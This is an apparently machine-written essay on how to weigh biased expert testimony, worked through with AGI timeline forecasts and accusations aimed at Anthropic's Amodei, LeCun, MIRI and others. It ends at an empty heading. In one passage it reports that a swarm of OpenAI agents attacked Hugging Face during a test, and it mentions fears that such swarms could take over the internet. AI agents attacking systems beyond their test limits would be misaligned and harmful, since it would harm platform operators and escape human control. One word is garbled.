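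Advice from a source who may be unreliable is still evidence. In one of their examples, a man has no idea whether to invest in a company, and a recommendation from someone he thinks reliable makes him 99.5% confident that he should. He then hears that she is a sociopath. If he now gives her only an even chance of being reliable, his confidence drops to 75%, still well above 50%. In another example, a woman is already 80% sure that she should give up smoking, and her doctor's advice makes her 99.9% sure. When she learns that the doctor smokes, she drops only to 92%. The same doubt about the source lowers the investor's confidence by nearly 25 points and the smoker's by about 8. Bias arguments should have the most effect on people who know little about a question apart from what the speaker told them.

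A doubtful source also limits how far a good argument can move a reader. In *Argument Content and Argument Source*, Hahn, Harris and Corner showed that if a listener thinks a claim is 50% likely and gives its source a 60% chance of being reliable, even the strongest argument cannot raise her confidence above 80%. This limit applies to arguments she has to take on trust, since an argument she can check depends less on its author.

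A bias argument can still lower a reader's estimate below 20% if that 20% already included the expert's opinion. Suppose she started at 6% for AGI before 2030 and rose to 20% only because an expert who seemed unbiased predicted it. If she learns that he would have predicted it whatever the evidence, she should return to 6%. His bias is still no evidence against early AGI, so she is only removing the support his opinion seemed to provide.

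Discrediting one expert can also move a reader toward the view of another who disagrees. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman considers a novice who hears two experts contradict each other. If she has excellent evidence that one is biased, no such evidence about the other, and nothing else to go on, he thinks she should trust the other more. In the example, two unmotivated experts who disagree offset each other and leave the reader at 20%. If the one who says "before 2030" has the motive, the reader moves to about 9%, because that expert's statement no longer fully offsets the other's.

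### When a statement counts against itself

Some statements are evidence for the opposite. Oaksford and Hahn give the simple case of a liar, whose word makes the contrary more likely because he is more likely to say something when it is false than when it is true. If a forecaster would say "before 2030" with probability 0.3 if that is true and 0.6 if it is false, hearing him say it should lower the reader's probability from 20% to 11%. Few people with a motive are like this. A founder who always announces early dates is uninformative, because she would announce them whether or not they were right. A contrarian who denies whatever well-informed people believe would be a better example, provided that well-informed people are usually right.

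A weak argument from someone with every reason to give a strong one can also count against the claim. If a prosecutor calls a single witness with circumstantial evidence, a juror may reasonably wonder why there was nothing better. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, tested this with a game. Two contestants can see five sticks, each between one and nine inches long, but a judge cannot. One contestant wins if the judge decides that the sticks average more than five inches, and the other wins if the judge decides they average less. Each may show the judge one stick. If the contestant who wants "longer" shows a six-inch stick, it is above the midpoint, but it may also be the longest of the five. In that case none of the others is over six inches, and the average is probably below five.

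The researchers asked 723 people which stick each contestant would choose to show, then had them act as judge. About two-thirds expected a contestant to show the strongest evidence first. When these people saw a weak stick, their average belief in the contestant's side fell to 34.7 on a scale where 50 is neutral. The rest did not expect this, and their average stayed at 50.1. Ulrike Hahn and colleagues had earlier modelled a similar effect, in which faint praise lowers someone's opinion of the person praised.

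So if the laboratory head shows investors only one unimpressive chart, a listener may reasonably lower his estimate for 2028 if he believes she would have shown a better one if she had it. But AI companies sometimes have reasons to withhold their best evidence, as Anthropic did when it redacted data from METR's report. When a company has such reasons, a weak public case shows much less about what it knows.

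### Statements against interest

The motive that makes the expert's "before 2030" weaker evidence would make "not before 2030" stronger evidence. Assuming he always gives one of these two answers, the probability that he says "not before 2030" without the motive is 0.2 if AGI is coming by then and 0.8 if it is not. That one-to-four ratio lowers the reader's estimate from 20% to about 6%. With the motive, the probabilities are 0.05 and 0.4, and the one-to-eight ratio lowers her estimate to about 3%.

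The extra strength of his denial depends on how the motive works. In this example, it prevents three-quarters of his mistaken denials, cutting their probability from 0.2 to 0.05, but only half of his correct ones, cutting theirs from 0.8 to 0.4. Suppose instead that half the time he says "before 2030" without looking at the evidence, and otherwise he answers as an unmotivated expert would. Both kinds of denial then become half as common, so their ratio stays at one to four and the reader's estimate drops to 6%, as it would after a denial from an unmotivated expert. In either case, she can give a statement against interest as much weight as she would if an unmotivated expert had made it, but she needs to know something about the motive before giving it more.

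Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs. Of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. If the drugs were equally good, many unfavourable conclusions never appeared in company-sponsored work, and the few that did deserve at least the usual weight. But companies may have paid for studies of more promising drugs, in which case bias explains less of the gap.

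A motivated expert can also keep quiet rather than say something against her interest. So even if staff at AI companies seldom say "not before 2030" in public, many of them may believe it. A reader also has to know which forecast would serve an expert's interest before judging that a statement goes against it. For example, a laboratory head who worries more about regulation than about investors may find a late date convenient.

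### Experts who share a bias

Agreement between experts can change a reader's estimate a lot. If three unmotivated experts independently conclude "before 2030", their likelihood ratios multiply to 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, and she goes from 20% to about 94%. If two of them are repeating what the third told them, she has evidence from only one expert and should go only to 50%. Three motivated experts who judge the matter independently also take her only to about 50%, because their likelihood ratios multiply to 1.58 × 1.58 × 1.58, or about 4.

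Goldman derives the general rule from Bayes' theorem. Once a reader has taken one expert's opinion into account, a second expert who agrees should move her further only if he was more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. A guru's blind follower fails this test because he would agree either way. So does someone who agrees with the guru only 40% of the time, if he agrees just as often when the guru is wrong as when the guru is right. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector.

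A second expert can pass the test without working in isolation. He may have run his own experiment, or listened to the first expert's reasons, looked for objections she had missed, and found that none succeeded. The twenty colleagues who agree with the laboratory engineer about 2028 may all have talked to the same chief scientist, but their agreement still adds evidence if they would have objected to a bad argument.

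In *When experts disagree*, Coady rejects the general principle behind Goldman's argument, that opinions add nothing unless they are independent. He thinks the formal proof rests on an illegitimate assumption and the examples are unconvincing. A follower may provide some evidence if he chose carefully whom to follow. For example, if three people each adopted one forecaster's date because they had checked her past predictions, their choice is a reason to trust her more.

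Goldman worries more about a bias that affects a whole discipline than about one person's fees, because it is harder for an outsider to notice. He suggests, for example, that researchers competing for funds may habitually exaggerate the strength of their evidence. If everyone in a field does this, asking another researcher in it for a second opinion will not help.

Suppose the reader starts with a 20% estimate that AGI will arrive before 2030. She thinks there is an even chance that everyone in some field would say "before 2030" whatever the evidence, and that otherwise they are independent, unmotivated and right 80% of the time. If one expert from the field says "before 2030", her estimate rises to about 27%. If she hears from three and they all say it, her estimate is also about 27%, but if she hears from ten and they all say it, her estimate is only about 22%. Independent experts would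 seldom be unanimous. Even if AGI were coming before 2030, all ten would say so only about 11% of the time. Unanimity therefore makes a shared bias more likely, and one or two dissenters would have made the majority more credible.

### A bias measured in years

Most forecasters give a date with a range around it instead of a yes or no, and a reader can treat bias as a shift in the date. Suppose, again with made-up figures, that an expert's central estimate is 2029 and that forecasts like his are typically wrong by about 5 years in either direction. A critic gives good reason to think that the expert's motive makes his dates about 3 years too early, but this correction could easily be wrong by 3 years. The reader should move the central estimate to 2032. If the two errors are independent, their squares add, so the new typical error is √(5² + 3²), or about 5.8 years.

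The correction makes very late dates much more likely. If the errors follow a bell curve, the uncorrected forecast gives AGI about a 1.4% chance of arriving after 2040. The three-year shift raises this to 5.5%, and the added uncertainty raises it again to 8.5%. A bell curve is only a rough guide, because it gives some probability to years that have already passed.

If the critic has shown that something distorted the expert's judgment but not in which direction, the reader should leave the date at 2029 and only widen the error to 5.8 years. People who argue from bias often treat any sign of distortion as a reason to move the date towards their own.

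Moving an expert's date from 2029 to 2032 is consistent with the rule that discounting only leads a reader back toward her earlier view, because she combines his corrected date with her own. Suppose she had expected AGI around 2045, with a typical error of 10 years. The usual method weights each date by one divided by the square of its error. If she took the expert's 2029 at face value, she would move to about 2032. If she used his corrected date of 2032 instead, she would move to about 2035, still ten years earlier than her original estimate. If she had so little idea of the size of his bias that her correction could be wrong by 30 years, she would move only to about 2044.

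Medical researchers have made this kind of correction with real data. In *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis*, Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2009) reanalysed eight studies of a treatment in antenatal care, most of which had weak designs. They asked for opinions on the size and uncertainty of each study's biases, and adjusted the results accordingly. The adjustment moved the combined estimate about 10% further from "no effect" and almost tripled its variance, which is the square of the typical error. In this case, allowing for bias increased the uncertainty much more than it changed the estimate.

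### Do people discount testimony in this way?

Pragma-dialectics, a theory of argument that Frans van Eemeren helped to develop, treats a discussion as an activity with rules, one of which forbids people to prevent each other from putting forward a view. Personal attacks often break this rule. The theory counts those that do as fallacies, which implies that they should not change anyone's belief in the conclusion. *Toward an experimental account of argumentation* (Lillo-Unglaube, Canales-Johnson and colleagues, 2014) summarises experiments in which van Eemeren's group asked people how reasonable they found such attacks. People found direct abuse the least reasonable and were more tolerant of attacks that pointed out a contradiction between someone's words and deeds.

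An attack can seem unreasonable and still be convincing, so Oaksford and Hahn tested how much attacks lower belief in a claim. They gave 32 psychology students 16 short dialogues. In some, a woman recommends a contractor as the only firm in the Netherlands that can handle an enormous job, and someone objects that her father-in-law owns it. In others, a man praises Ford cars, and someone replies that he knows nothing about cars. The students rated how convinced a listener should be after the attack, and later rated how convinced the listener had seemed before it. The average rating was 0.50 before the attack and 0.37 after it. The father-in-law objection worked about as well as a control attack that broke no rule, which pointed out that a scientist vouching for her own integrity had twice tampered with her results.

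Their Bayesian model accounted for 96% of the variation in the average ratings, but this fit is less impressive because the researchers adjusted four of the model's inputs by hand to match the ratings. These inputs, which ranged from 0.12 to 0.38, represented what the listener believed before hearing any testimony. In all four conditions, belief after the attack was still higher than this starting point, as it should be if people discount a source without taking its bias as evidence for the opposite. But nobody had measured the starting beliefs directly.

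Harris, Hsu and Madsen (2012) had already run a stricter test, without such an adjustment, in *Because Hitler did it! quantitative tests of Bayesian argumentation using ad hominem*. They studied the argument that something must be bad because Hitler did it. In two experiments, they used probabilities stated by the participants to calculate how convincing each argument should be, and in a third they supplied the relevant frequencies. The participants' ratings matched the calculations well in all three.

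Bhatia and Oaksford (2015), in *Discounting testimony with the argument ad hominem*, revisited van Eemeren's experiment but measured how much people changed their beliefs instead of how reasonable they found the arguments. They concluded that pragma-dialectics could not explain the results and that people are extremely sensitive to whether a fact about a speaker is relevant to the claim. They also doubted that jurors can ignore a witness's bad character when a judge tells them to.

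People may still misjudge which facts about a speaker matter most. In *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018) showed 439 students and then 199 other American adults unfamiliar or invented scientific claims, such as that a chemical in a foot powder lowers the risk of some cancers. Some claims came with a criticism, for example that the research had no control group or that the scientist had been a paid consultant to the manufacturer for over eight years. On a six-point scale, flaws in the research lowered the students' support by 0.63 points and conflicts of interest lowered it by 0.59. Among the other adults, the drops were 0.57 and 0.83, but the difference between them was not statistically significant.

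Neither group reacted much to reading that the scientist's peers thought him sloppy or that his degree came from a university with low standards. This is hard to reconcile with the testimony model, since a careless scientist is also more likely to assert something false. Perhaps a vague report about reputation was less convincing than a specific fact about money. The experiments also can't show whether people discounted the conflicted scientists too much, because every claim was attributed to a scientist and nobody knows what the participants would have believed without that attribution.

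## Which biases are AI forecasters accused of, and which way do they point?

To correct a forecast for bias, a reader must know which way the bias pushes. Critics have accused AI forecasters of at least seven biases, each of which could push a forecast in either direction. When AGI will arrive is also a separate question from how dangerous it will be, since someone can expect AGI in 2028 and think it will be harmless.

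| Alleged cause | How it could make AI seem nearer or more dangerous | How it could make AI seem further off or safer |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Early dates attract investors, and warnings may bring rules that burden rivals | Warnings frighten customers and invite rules that burden the company itself |
| Livelihoods at safety organisations | Donors pay for work on a danger they believe in | Donors may give up on a danger that looks hopeless |
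| Professional pride and respectability | A forecaster enjoys being one of the few who see what is coming | A researcher defends a life's work, or wants to sound sober |
| Hope of living to see AGI | A forecaster wants AI to cure diseases in time to help her | Someone who dreads AGI wants it to come after his children's lifetimes |
| The appeal of apocalyptic stories | A story in which the world ends is gripping | Stories about false prophets make any warning sound foolish |
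| The assumption that life will go on as before | People used to fast progress in AI assume it will continue | People assume that the next decade will resemble the last |
| Social pressure | Worried friends respect worry | Colleagues laugh at it |

### Warnings as marketing or a bid for regulation

In May 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, accused Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, of turning reasonable concerns into sensational headlines. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an article hostile to Anthropic, quotes Sacks's remarks on the All-In podcast. Sacks agreed that people could legitimately worry about mass unemployment or losing control of AI, but he thought the company was hyping these worries far beyond the evidence, and suspected "an agenda". In October 2025 he described that agenda as a "sophisticated regulatory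 capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture happens when companies get governments to write rules in the companies' favor.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, made a similar accusation the following month. After Anthropic reported a cyberattack that AI carried out with almost no human oversight, Senator Chris Murphy called for tougher regulation. According to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*, LeCun replied that companies like Anthropic were using questionable studies to scare people into supporting rules that would shut out open models, which anyone can download and run. LeCun had an interest too, because he still worked for Meta, which had released open models.

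This mechanism would lead AI companies to exaggerate the danger. It would also lead them to forecast early dates for it, since legislators seldom hurry to deal with a danger that is decades away.

In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker made nearly the opposite complaint, blaming Amodei's warnings for helping to cause a public backlash, particularly against data centres, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei defends AI warnings, says public backlash reflects 'crisis in trust'* (2026). Baker wanted him to advocate more positively for his industry. Amodei answered on August 15 that he had discussed risks and benefits about equally. He argued that people distrusted technology companies in general, and that the fairest criticism of AI companies was that they had not yet delivered the benefits they promised. He added that many people outside Silicon Valley see regulation as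 a limit on corporate power. Sacks replied two days later that regulation often results from wealthy industry groups persuading governments to write the rules they want.

If Baker is right, the warnings are bad marketing. *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei* (De Agostini, 2026) reported on October 2 an interview in which LeCun called talk of AI killing everyone the worst marketing campaign imaginable. Seven weeks later, according to NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit* (2026), he wrote that Amodei had been hyping dangers ever since GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, so that open models would become illegal and Amodei would stay in control. Both claims could be true if the warnings drive away customers but win Amodei favourable laws. But then a critic can't also say that Amodei issues them to sell his products.

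Amodei has denied that Anthropic ever advocated a ban on open models, but rules well short of a ban could still hurt Anthropic's competitors. The timing of his warnings is a better defense. He was at OpenAI when it released GPT-2, and Anthropic did not exist until 2021, so a wish to protect Anthropic cannot have caused his early warnings, although it could have made the later ones stronger. LeCun accuses him of a personal desire for control, which could predate Anthropic but is much harder to check than a company's finances.

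LeCun's own forecast passes a similar test. He now runs AMI Labs, which is developing an alternative to large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as Claude. He gains if people believe his forecast that language models will never reach human-level intelligence. But The Decoder's *Meta AI chief scientist LeCun's latest comment reveals deep industry split*, from June 2025, reports that he had advised students a year earlier not to work on language models. So he held the view before he had the company, though he was already working on the alternative at Meta and may have been proud of it.

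### Reactions to Amodei's call to slow down

Amodei (2026) noted in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, that Anthropic's support for regulation had already led to accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture. He called on the industry to improve its models more slowly, for two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. And in July, during a test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that act on their own, had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democracies coordinate, and that governments seek agreements with authoritarian states.

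Financial Express' *We must slow the pace* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed the same day and that Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right. According to The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate*, President Trump called fears of an AI takeover a "hoax", and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argued that companies already had strong incentives to make their systems safe. David Krueger, a researcher at the University of Montreal, thought regulation was not enough and wanted an indefinite international moratorium.

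Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026), published four days after the essay, explains how Anthropic could profit. A company that adopts a costly precaution alone is at a disadvantage, but it can gain if the state then forces the same precaution on rivals who find it more burdensome. The newspaper compares this to economist Bruce Yandle's "Bootleggers and Baptists", an alliance between people who want a ban on moral grounds and people who make money from it. It says Amodei plays both roles.

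On this account, Altman's agreement is weak evidence of danger, because the head of another leading company would welcome such rules whether or not AI was dangerous. But Zuckerberg also runs a very large AI company, and he opposed an industry-wide slowdown, so running an established company doesn't reliably predict which side someone will take.

Il Foglio also complains that Amodei did not explain how he got from one incident to a threat to the whole internet within a year. This objection is better than the one about his motives because anyone can check it against the passage, and it would apply equally if a charity had published it. The only support the passage gives for the 6 to 12 months is the general pace of AI development.

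In October, The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* asked who benefits from expensive AI rules and argued that they would strangle new companies. But the rules Amodei wants apply to companies with the most advanced models. A small firm that builds an app would be exempt. The rules could still hold back a well-funded newcomer trying to catch up, so the accusation is stronger if it is limited to that kind of competitor.

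Amodei (2026) set out five principles for legislation in a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30. He said that Anthropic had often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks and had stopped using any new frontier model for research on future models for the first 14 days. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

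Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) responded the next day that one must first understand people's interests to understand what they do. Anthropic had just sold shares to the public at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, and the article alleges that the institutions that would oversee AI have close financial and personal ties to the company. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, objected that Amodei had a plan for controlling AI but none for controlling the officials who would regulate it.

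The delay is some evidence that the warnings are more than talk. American AI companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another, so a six-week delay could erase a good part of any lead Anthropic has. But Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the essay. Investors may have expected the company to gain from the proposed rules, or they may have been reacting to something else.

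Other critics accused Amodei of making AI sound too safe. He claims in his second essay that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Amodei "has to take this position", because nothing else could justify Anthropic's strategy of building frontier AI to set an example. The critics disagree about whether Amodei's position leads him to exaggerate the danger or play it down. Both could be partly right, since a company that wants regulation but also wants to keep building has a reason to describe the danger as serious and manageable.

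### The livelihoods of safety organisations

People who study the dangers of AI often work for organisations that depend on donors who fear those dangers. Rob Bensinger worked on communications for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its very pessimistic view of AI. In a 2023 exchange, the forecaster Nuño Sempere pointed out to him that nobody is paid by a "Machine Intelligence Skepticism Institute". Sempere was mostly worried about which arguments people get paid to produce, which is a different problem from dishonesty.

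Wilcox (2026), in *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom*, extends the accusation to the press. He writes that Dustin Moskovitz, an early backer of Anthropic, helps fund the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which has placed journalists at major newspapers. He adds that a communications firm was seeking interviews for Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026 and warned of catastrophe. Neither fact shows that a story was false or that Coxon was insincere. Someone with a sincere warning may also want help reaching journalists.

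Bensinger replied to Sempere that MIRI started out trying to bring about AGI as fast as possible, so it had an incentive to think AGI important but not to think it frightening. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, changed his mind in the first few years, while most of the people around him were enthusiastic about technology. Peter Thiel, its first big donor, had supported it as a group of optimists and stopped within a few years when he found it too gloomy. Bensinger doubts that MIRI has more money today than it would have had as an optimistic organisation. He concedes that none of this shows MIRI is right, because people can be wrong without a financial incentive.

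Bensinger was defending his employer, and nobody can observe how much money MIRI would have raised if it had been optimistic. If his history is accurate, it is good evidence that money did not cause the original change of mind. It is weaker evidence about why the opinion has lasted. Once an organisation has donors and staff who believe in a danger, an employee who stops believing in it has more to lose than the founder did.

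### Respectability and social pressure

Bensinger also considered other groups' short-term incentives, such as money, publications and the approval of friends, and offered his conclusions as guesses. Effective altruists, who appear in the table at two dates, belong to a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good.

| Group | What Bensinger thinks it rewards | The likely effect |
|---|---|---|
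| Academics in general | Sounding respectable and publishing in leading journals | They ignore the dangers of advanced AI |
| Journalists | Sensational stories, more often bad news than good, though respected newspapers also want to sound like academics | Unclear, because the pressures conflict |
| Machine-learning researchers | Denying that their field is dangerous, while sounding moderate | They admit only minor risks or say nothing |
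| The technology enthusiasts from whom MIRI grew | Optimism about rapid progress | Too little worry, though the pressure has weakened |
| Effective altruists around 2010 | Avoiding ideas that sound crankish and do nothing about malaria or factory farming | Too little worry |
| Effective altruists around 2023 | Agreeing with worried leaders and funders without sounding extreme | Medium-sized probabilities of disaster |

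He concluded that people probably make somewhat more arguments against AI risk than they would if only the evidence mattered, mainly because machine-learning researchers are numerous and others defer to them. Although this conclusion suits MIRI, he also admitted, against MIRI's interest, that by 2023 effective altruists had both financial and social incentives to worry about AI risk.

Pressure to be moderate has no fixed direction. It would raise the estimate of someone who privately gives AI a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and lower the estimate of someone who privately gives it 90%. Bensinger adds that even within effective altruism, some circles of friends think it stupid to worry about AI at all, while others think it stupid to put the chance of doom below 90%. So a critic who blames social pressure for a forecast needs to know what the forecaster's friends believe.

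The Blaze's *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026) disputes the idea that people lose respectability by voicing alarm about AI. It argues that warning about AI has become "a route to celebrity and political influence", and cites Coxon as its example. Bensinger wrote before Coxon's resignation made the news, and the rewards for such warnings may have changed since.

Amodei has also accused others of bias. In a January 2026 essay, he criticised "doomerism", by which he partly meant thinking about AI risks in a "quasi-religious way". Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, called this an ad hominem attack that let Amodei dismiss anyone much more worried than he is and protect himself from the same accusation. If Mowshowitz is right about the purpose, Amodei was trying to seem respectable by placing himself between two extremes.

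LeCun thinks pride leads Amodei the other way. In June 2025 he called Amodei a "doomer" who keeps working on AGI, and said that such a person must be dishonest or morally corrupt, or else have a "huge superiority complex" and believe that only he is fit to control AI. This leaves out Amodei's stated reason, that authoritarian states will build AI if careful companies do not. Readers may find that reason unconvincing, but LeCun needs to rule it out before concluding that only a character flaw could explain Amodei's work on AGI.

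Social pressure can also affect what job applicants say. Amodei writes that when one of Anthropic's responsible practices attracts new recruits, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz worries that some candidates may cite a practice to seem a good fit for Anthropic. Other companies would then overestimate how much researchers care about it.

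### Hope and dread

A forecaster who wants AI to cure diseases or extend her life has a reason to hope that AGI arrives before she dies. In 2007 the writer Kevin Kelly coined the term "Maes–Garreau law" for the tendency to predict that welcome technologies will arrive within one's own lifetime, and researchers have since tested whether AI forecasts follow it. Amodei could be suspected of this bias. He believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and writes that he feels the urgency personally because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. His hope might explain why he expects cures soon, but it doesn't explain why he wants to slow AI development.

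Critics also trace forecasts of disaster to fear. Valentine, who co-founded an organisation that teaches reasoning skills, says in *Consider chilling out in 2028* (a June 2025 post on the forum LessWrong) that he once used fear of the end of the world "like an addictive drug". His father believed that people who cannot face their own deaths project that fear onto the world. Valentine similarly suggests that some very intelligent people may carry pain from infancy, before they had words for it, and express it by describing the world as horrifying. When they meet, they confirm each other's horror. This feels like being heard but brings no comfort, so the sense of doom keeps growing.

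Valentine does not claim that this shows AI is safe, and he is not sure that the mechanism is at work. He suggests that if the situation in January 2028 feels much as it did in 2025, but people still say AGI is just around the corner, they should stop and consider whether emotion is driving their forecasts.

Commenters objected that most people they knew with fairly early timelines thought 2032 to 2037 was the most likely period, so an uneventful 2028 would not prove them wrong. One added that it would also be little evidence about how dangerous a superintelligence would be once it arrived. Another thought people should relax now and work harder as the end approaches, the reverse of what the post seemed to recommend. Valentine replied that they were discussing what would make AI timelines longer, whereas he wanted to know what they would expect to see if distress were driving the focus on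 doom. Nobody gave him a clear test, and his only suggestion was that predicted dates would keep slipping, which he called slow and noisy evidence.

Valentine also wondered whether the team behind *AI 2027* really believed in such an early date or wanted to frighten people. Daniel Kokotajlo, a member of the team, replied that he had honestly thought the timeline was that short, and that he now gave a 50% chance by the end of 2028. When another commenter pressed him, he pointed to a footnote on the scenario's front page saying that the team's central estimates were somewhat later than 2027. Theескenario was therefore more dramatic than the forecasts behind it, but the team had disclosed this. Kokotajlo's dates were moving later at the time, which fits Valentine's theory, but the group's dates moved much earlier in November 2026, which counts against it.

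The December 2025 post *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* compares the expectation of imminent AGI with millennialism, the belief that a final transformation of the world is near. It suggests that such beliefs have proved correct "0.00%" of the time. Commenters replied that the post's evidence did not justify so much confidence, and that even a 10% chance of AGI would be enough reason to work on its safety.

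Comparing forecasts of human extinction with failed prophecies has a further problem. If an earlier prophecy of extinction had come true, nobody would be here to count it, so survivors would find only failures in any case. This does not help a forecaster who says only that AGI is near, because people would have survived to record most other predicted transformations, and many of those predictions failed.

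### Where the ideas came from

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres have criticised the origins of these beliefs. Their 2024 paper *The TESCREAL bundle* is named after the initials of seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism (the project of improving human beings through technology), effective altruism and longtermism (which gives great moral weight to the far future). They argue that these movements grew out of twentieth-century eugenics and inspired the race to build AGI. In their view, people who promise utopia through AGI and people who fear extinction belong to the same tradition, and both draw attention away from the harm that AI companies do to people now.

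Ozy Brennan replied in the magazine *Asterisk* that Gebru and Torres treat very different philosophies as a single movement. Rejecting a forecast because of its intellectual origins would also be a genetic fallacy. The history may help explain why certain people took up the question and why their donors find it important. But MIRI came out of the same circle as the optimists it now opposes, so readers can't use that history to decide whose forecasts to correct, or by how much.

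LeCun made a narrower argument of this kind at a lecture in Paris on September 16, 2026. Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, "les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence* (2026) reports that he linked Amodei's warnings to effective altruism through money Anthropic received from Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to the movement. In the same lecture he argued that language models are too limited to lead to human-like intelligence, which, if correct, would make his argument about effective altruism unnecessary.

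### Assuming that life will go on as before

Those who expect rapid change often accuse sceptics of assuming that the future will resemble the past. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-speaking tree creature in *The Lord of the Rings*. He thinks people mistook AI for a mundane technology because they judged it by what it could do at the time. This bias would lead forecasters to predict dates that are too late and to underestimate the dangers.

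Sceptics can reply that the assumption is usually correct. Valentine's parents had heard in their youth that the air would be unbreathable by the 1970s, and they greeted each later scare with "This again." The Blaze makes the same argument about AI, noting that OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 in 2019 because of possible harm and that GPT-2 "didn't destroy civilization". But according to the same article, OpenAI was worried about fake news, impersonation and spam. To show that the warning was wrong, a critic would need to check what happened to spam and fake news.

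A forecaster who extends a curve of AI performance assumes that the trend will continue, while a sceptic assumes that ordinary life will continue as it is. Calling either assumption a bias does not show which one will turn out to be wrong.

### When one motive explains every forecast

A critic could attribute a forecast by the head of an AI laboratory to financial interest whether she predicted AGI by 2028 or by 2045, and whether she warned of disaster or sounded reassuring. If financial interest explains every possible forecast equally well, the forecast she made is no evidence that it influenced her.

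Bensinger suggests a way to tell whether critics are using such explanations honestly. Critics who examine people's incentives should sometimes conclude that someone acted against them. A critic who has never concluded this is probably choosing the motive after seeing the forecast.

To avoid this, the critic has to say which of the forecaster's statements he thinks the motive has changed, such as the date, the size of the danger, her degree of confidence or the policy she recommends. He also has to say whom she wants to influence, what they would do for her if they believed her, and what she would probably have said otherwise. If the laboratory head wants investors' money, we would expect her to give investors earlier dates than she gives her own planning staff, and we would expect the gap to narrow once she has the money. If she wants to burden her rivals, we would expect her to support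 rules that burden them more than her and oppose rules that do the reverse.

Amodei proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model could help to build its successor. This wait could hurt Anthropic more than any other company if Anthropic is ahead and gaining speed, but it could protect Anthropic if Google is about to overtake it. A critic who says that Amodei proposed the rule out of self-interest therefore needs to find out which company was ahead in November 2026, and which one Amodei believed was ahead.

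## Can fair-minded people be misled by which arguments reach them?

Forecasters with no money or pride at stake can still make the same mistake when the people who know an argument best are mostly people who liked it from the start. The economist Philip Trammell explained how in a blog post that the LessWrong forum user Noosphere89 quoted at length in *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (2025).

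### Ten rounds of argument

Trammell imagines people who hear an unusual claim, such as that AI safety research is the best use of charitable money, or that Sikhism is true. An advocate gives them a first round of arguments. How compelling each person finds the arguments depends on their true strength plus a random error, so some people overrate them and others underrate them. Those who aren't convinced leave. The others tell the advocate what still bothers them, the advocate replies with a second round, and the process repeats.

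Suppose that 1,000 people start, the full case takes ten rounds, and four in five of the people who hear any round accept it, whether or not the claim is true. (These figures, like the others in this section's worked examples, are made up.)

| Round | People who hear it | People who accept it | People who leave | Share of its hearers who go on to accept all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 800 | 200 | 11% |
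| 2 | 800 | 640 | 160 | 13% |
| 5 | 410 | 328 | 82 | 26% |
| 8 | 210 | 168 | 42 | 51% |
| 10 | 134 | 107 | 27 | 80% |

About 107 people accept every round, which is 11% of those who started but 80% of those who heard the last round. An outsider who consults the best-informed people will therefore find that most of them believe the claim, whether or not it is true. Trammell points out that if randomly chosen people had to hear the whole case, most would stay unconvinced. In this example, about 893 of the 1,000 would reject at least one round, assuming that those who left would have judged the later rounds as the others did.

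Trammell finds the effect more disturbing when the argument is a long, vague chain of inference in which each step seems plausible. A woman who leaves at round three rejects the third step, but 512 of the 640 people who heard it accepted it. A man who leaves at round seven thinks she was wrong about step three but rejects step seven, which four in five of the people who heard it accepted. The 107 people who accept every step can truthfully say that each sceptic rejected a step most of its hearers accepted. They feel very secure in their belief. Nobody has lied to them, and they may have reasoned as carefully as the people who left.

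A bad opening argument can make the believers even more united. Noosphere89 quotes the commentator 1a3orn, who compares some movements to the email fraud in which a supposed Nigerian official offers a fortune. The story is so implausible that sensible people delete it, which leaves the swindler with only the most promising victims. Suppose the first round convinces just 100 of the 1,000 people, but they are so sympathetic that 95% of those still listening accept each later round. Only 63 people end up believing everything, but they make up 95% of those who heard round ten. 1a3orn adds that a rude leader benefits similarly, because critics stop reading him and he can boast that nobody has refuted him. Nobody has to plan any of this, since belief systems with these features may last longer.

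### Sempere's doubts about the case for AI risk

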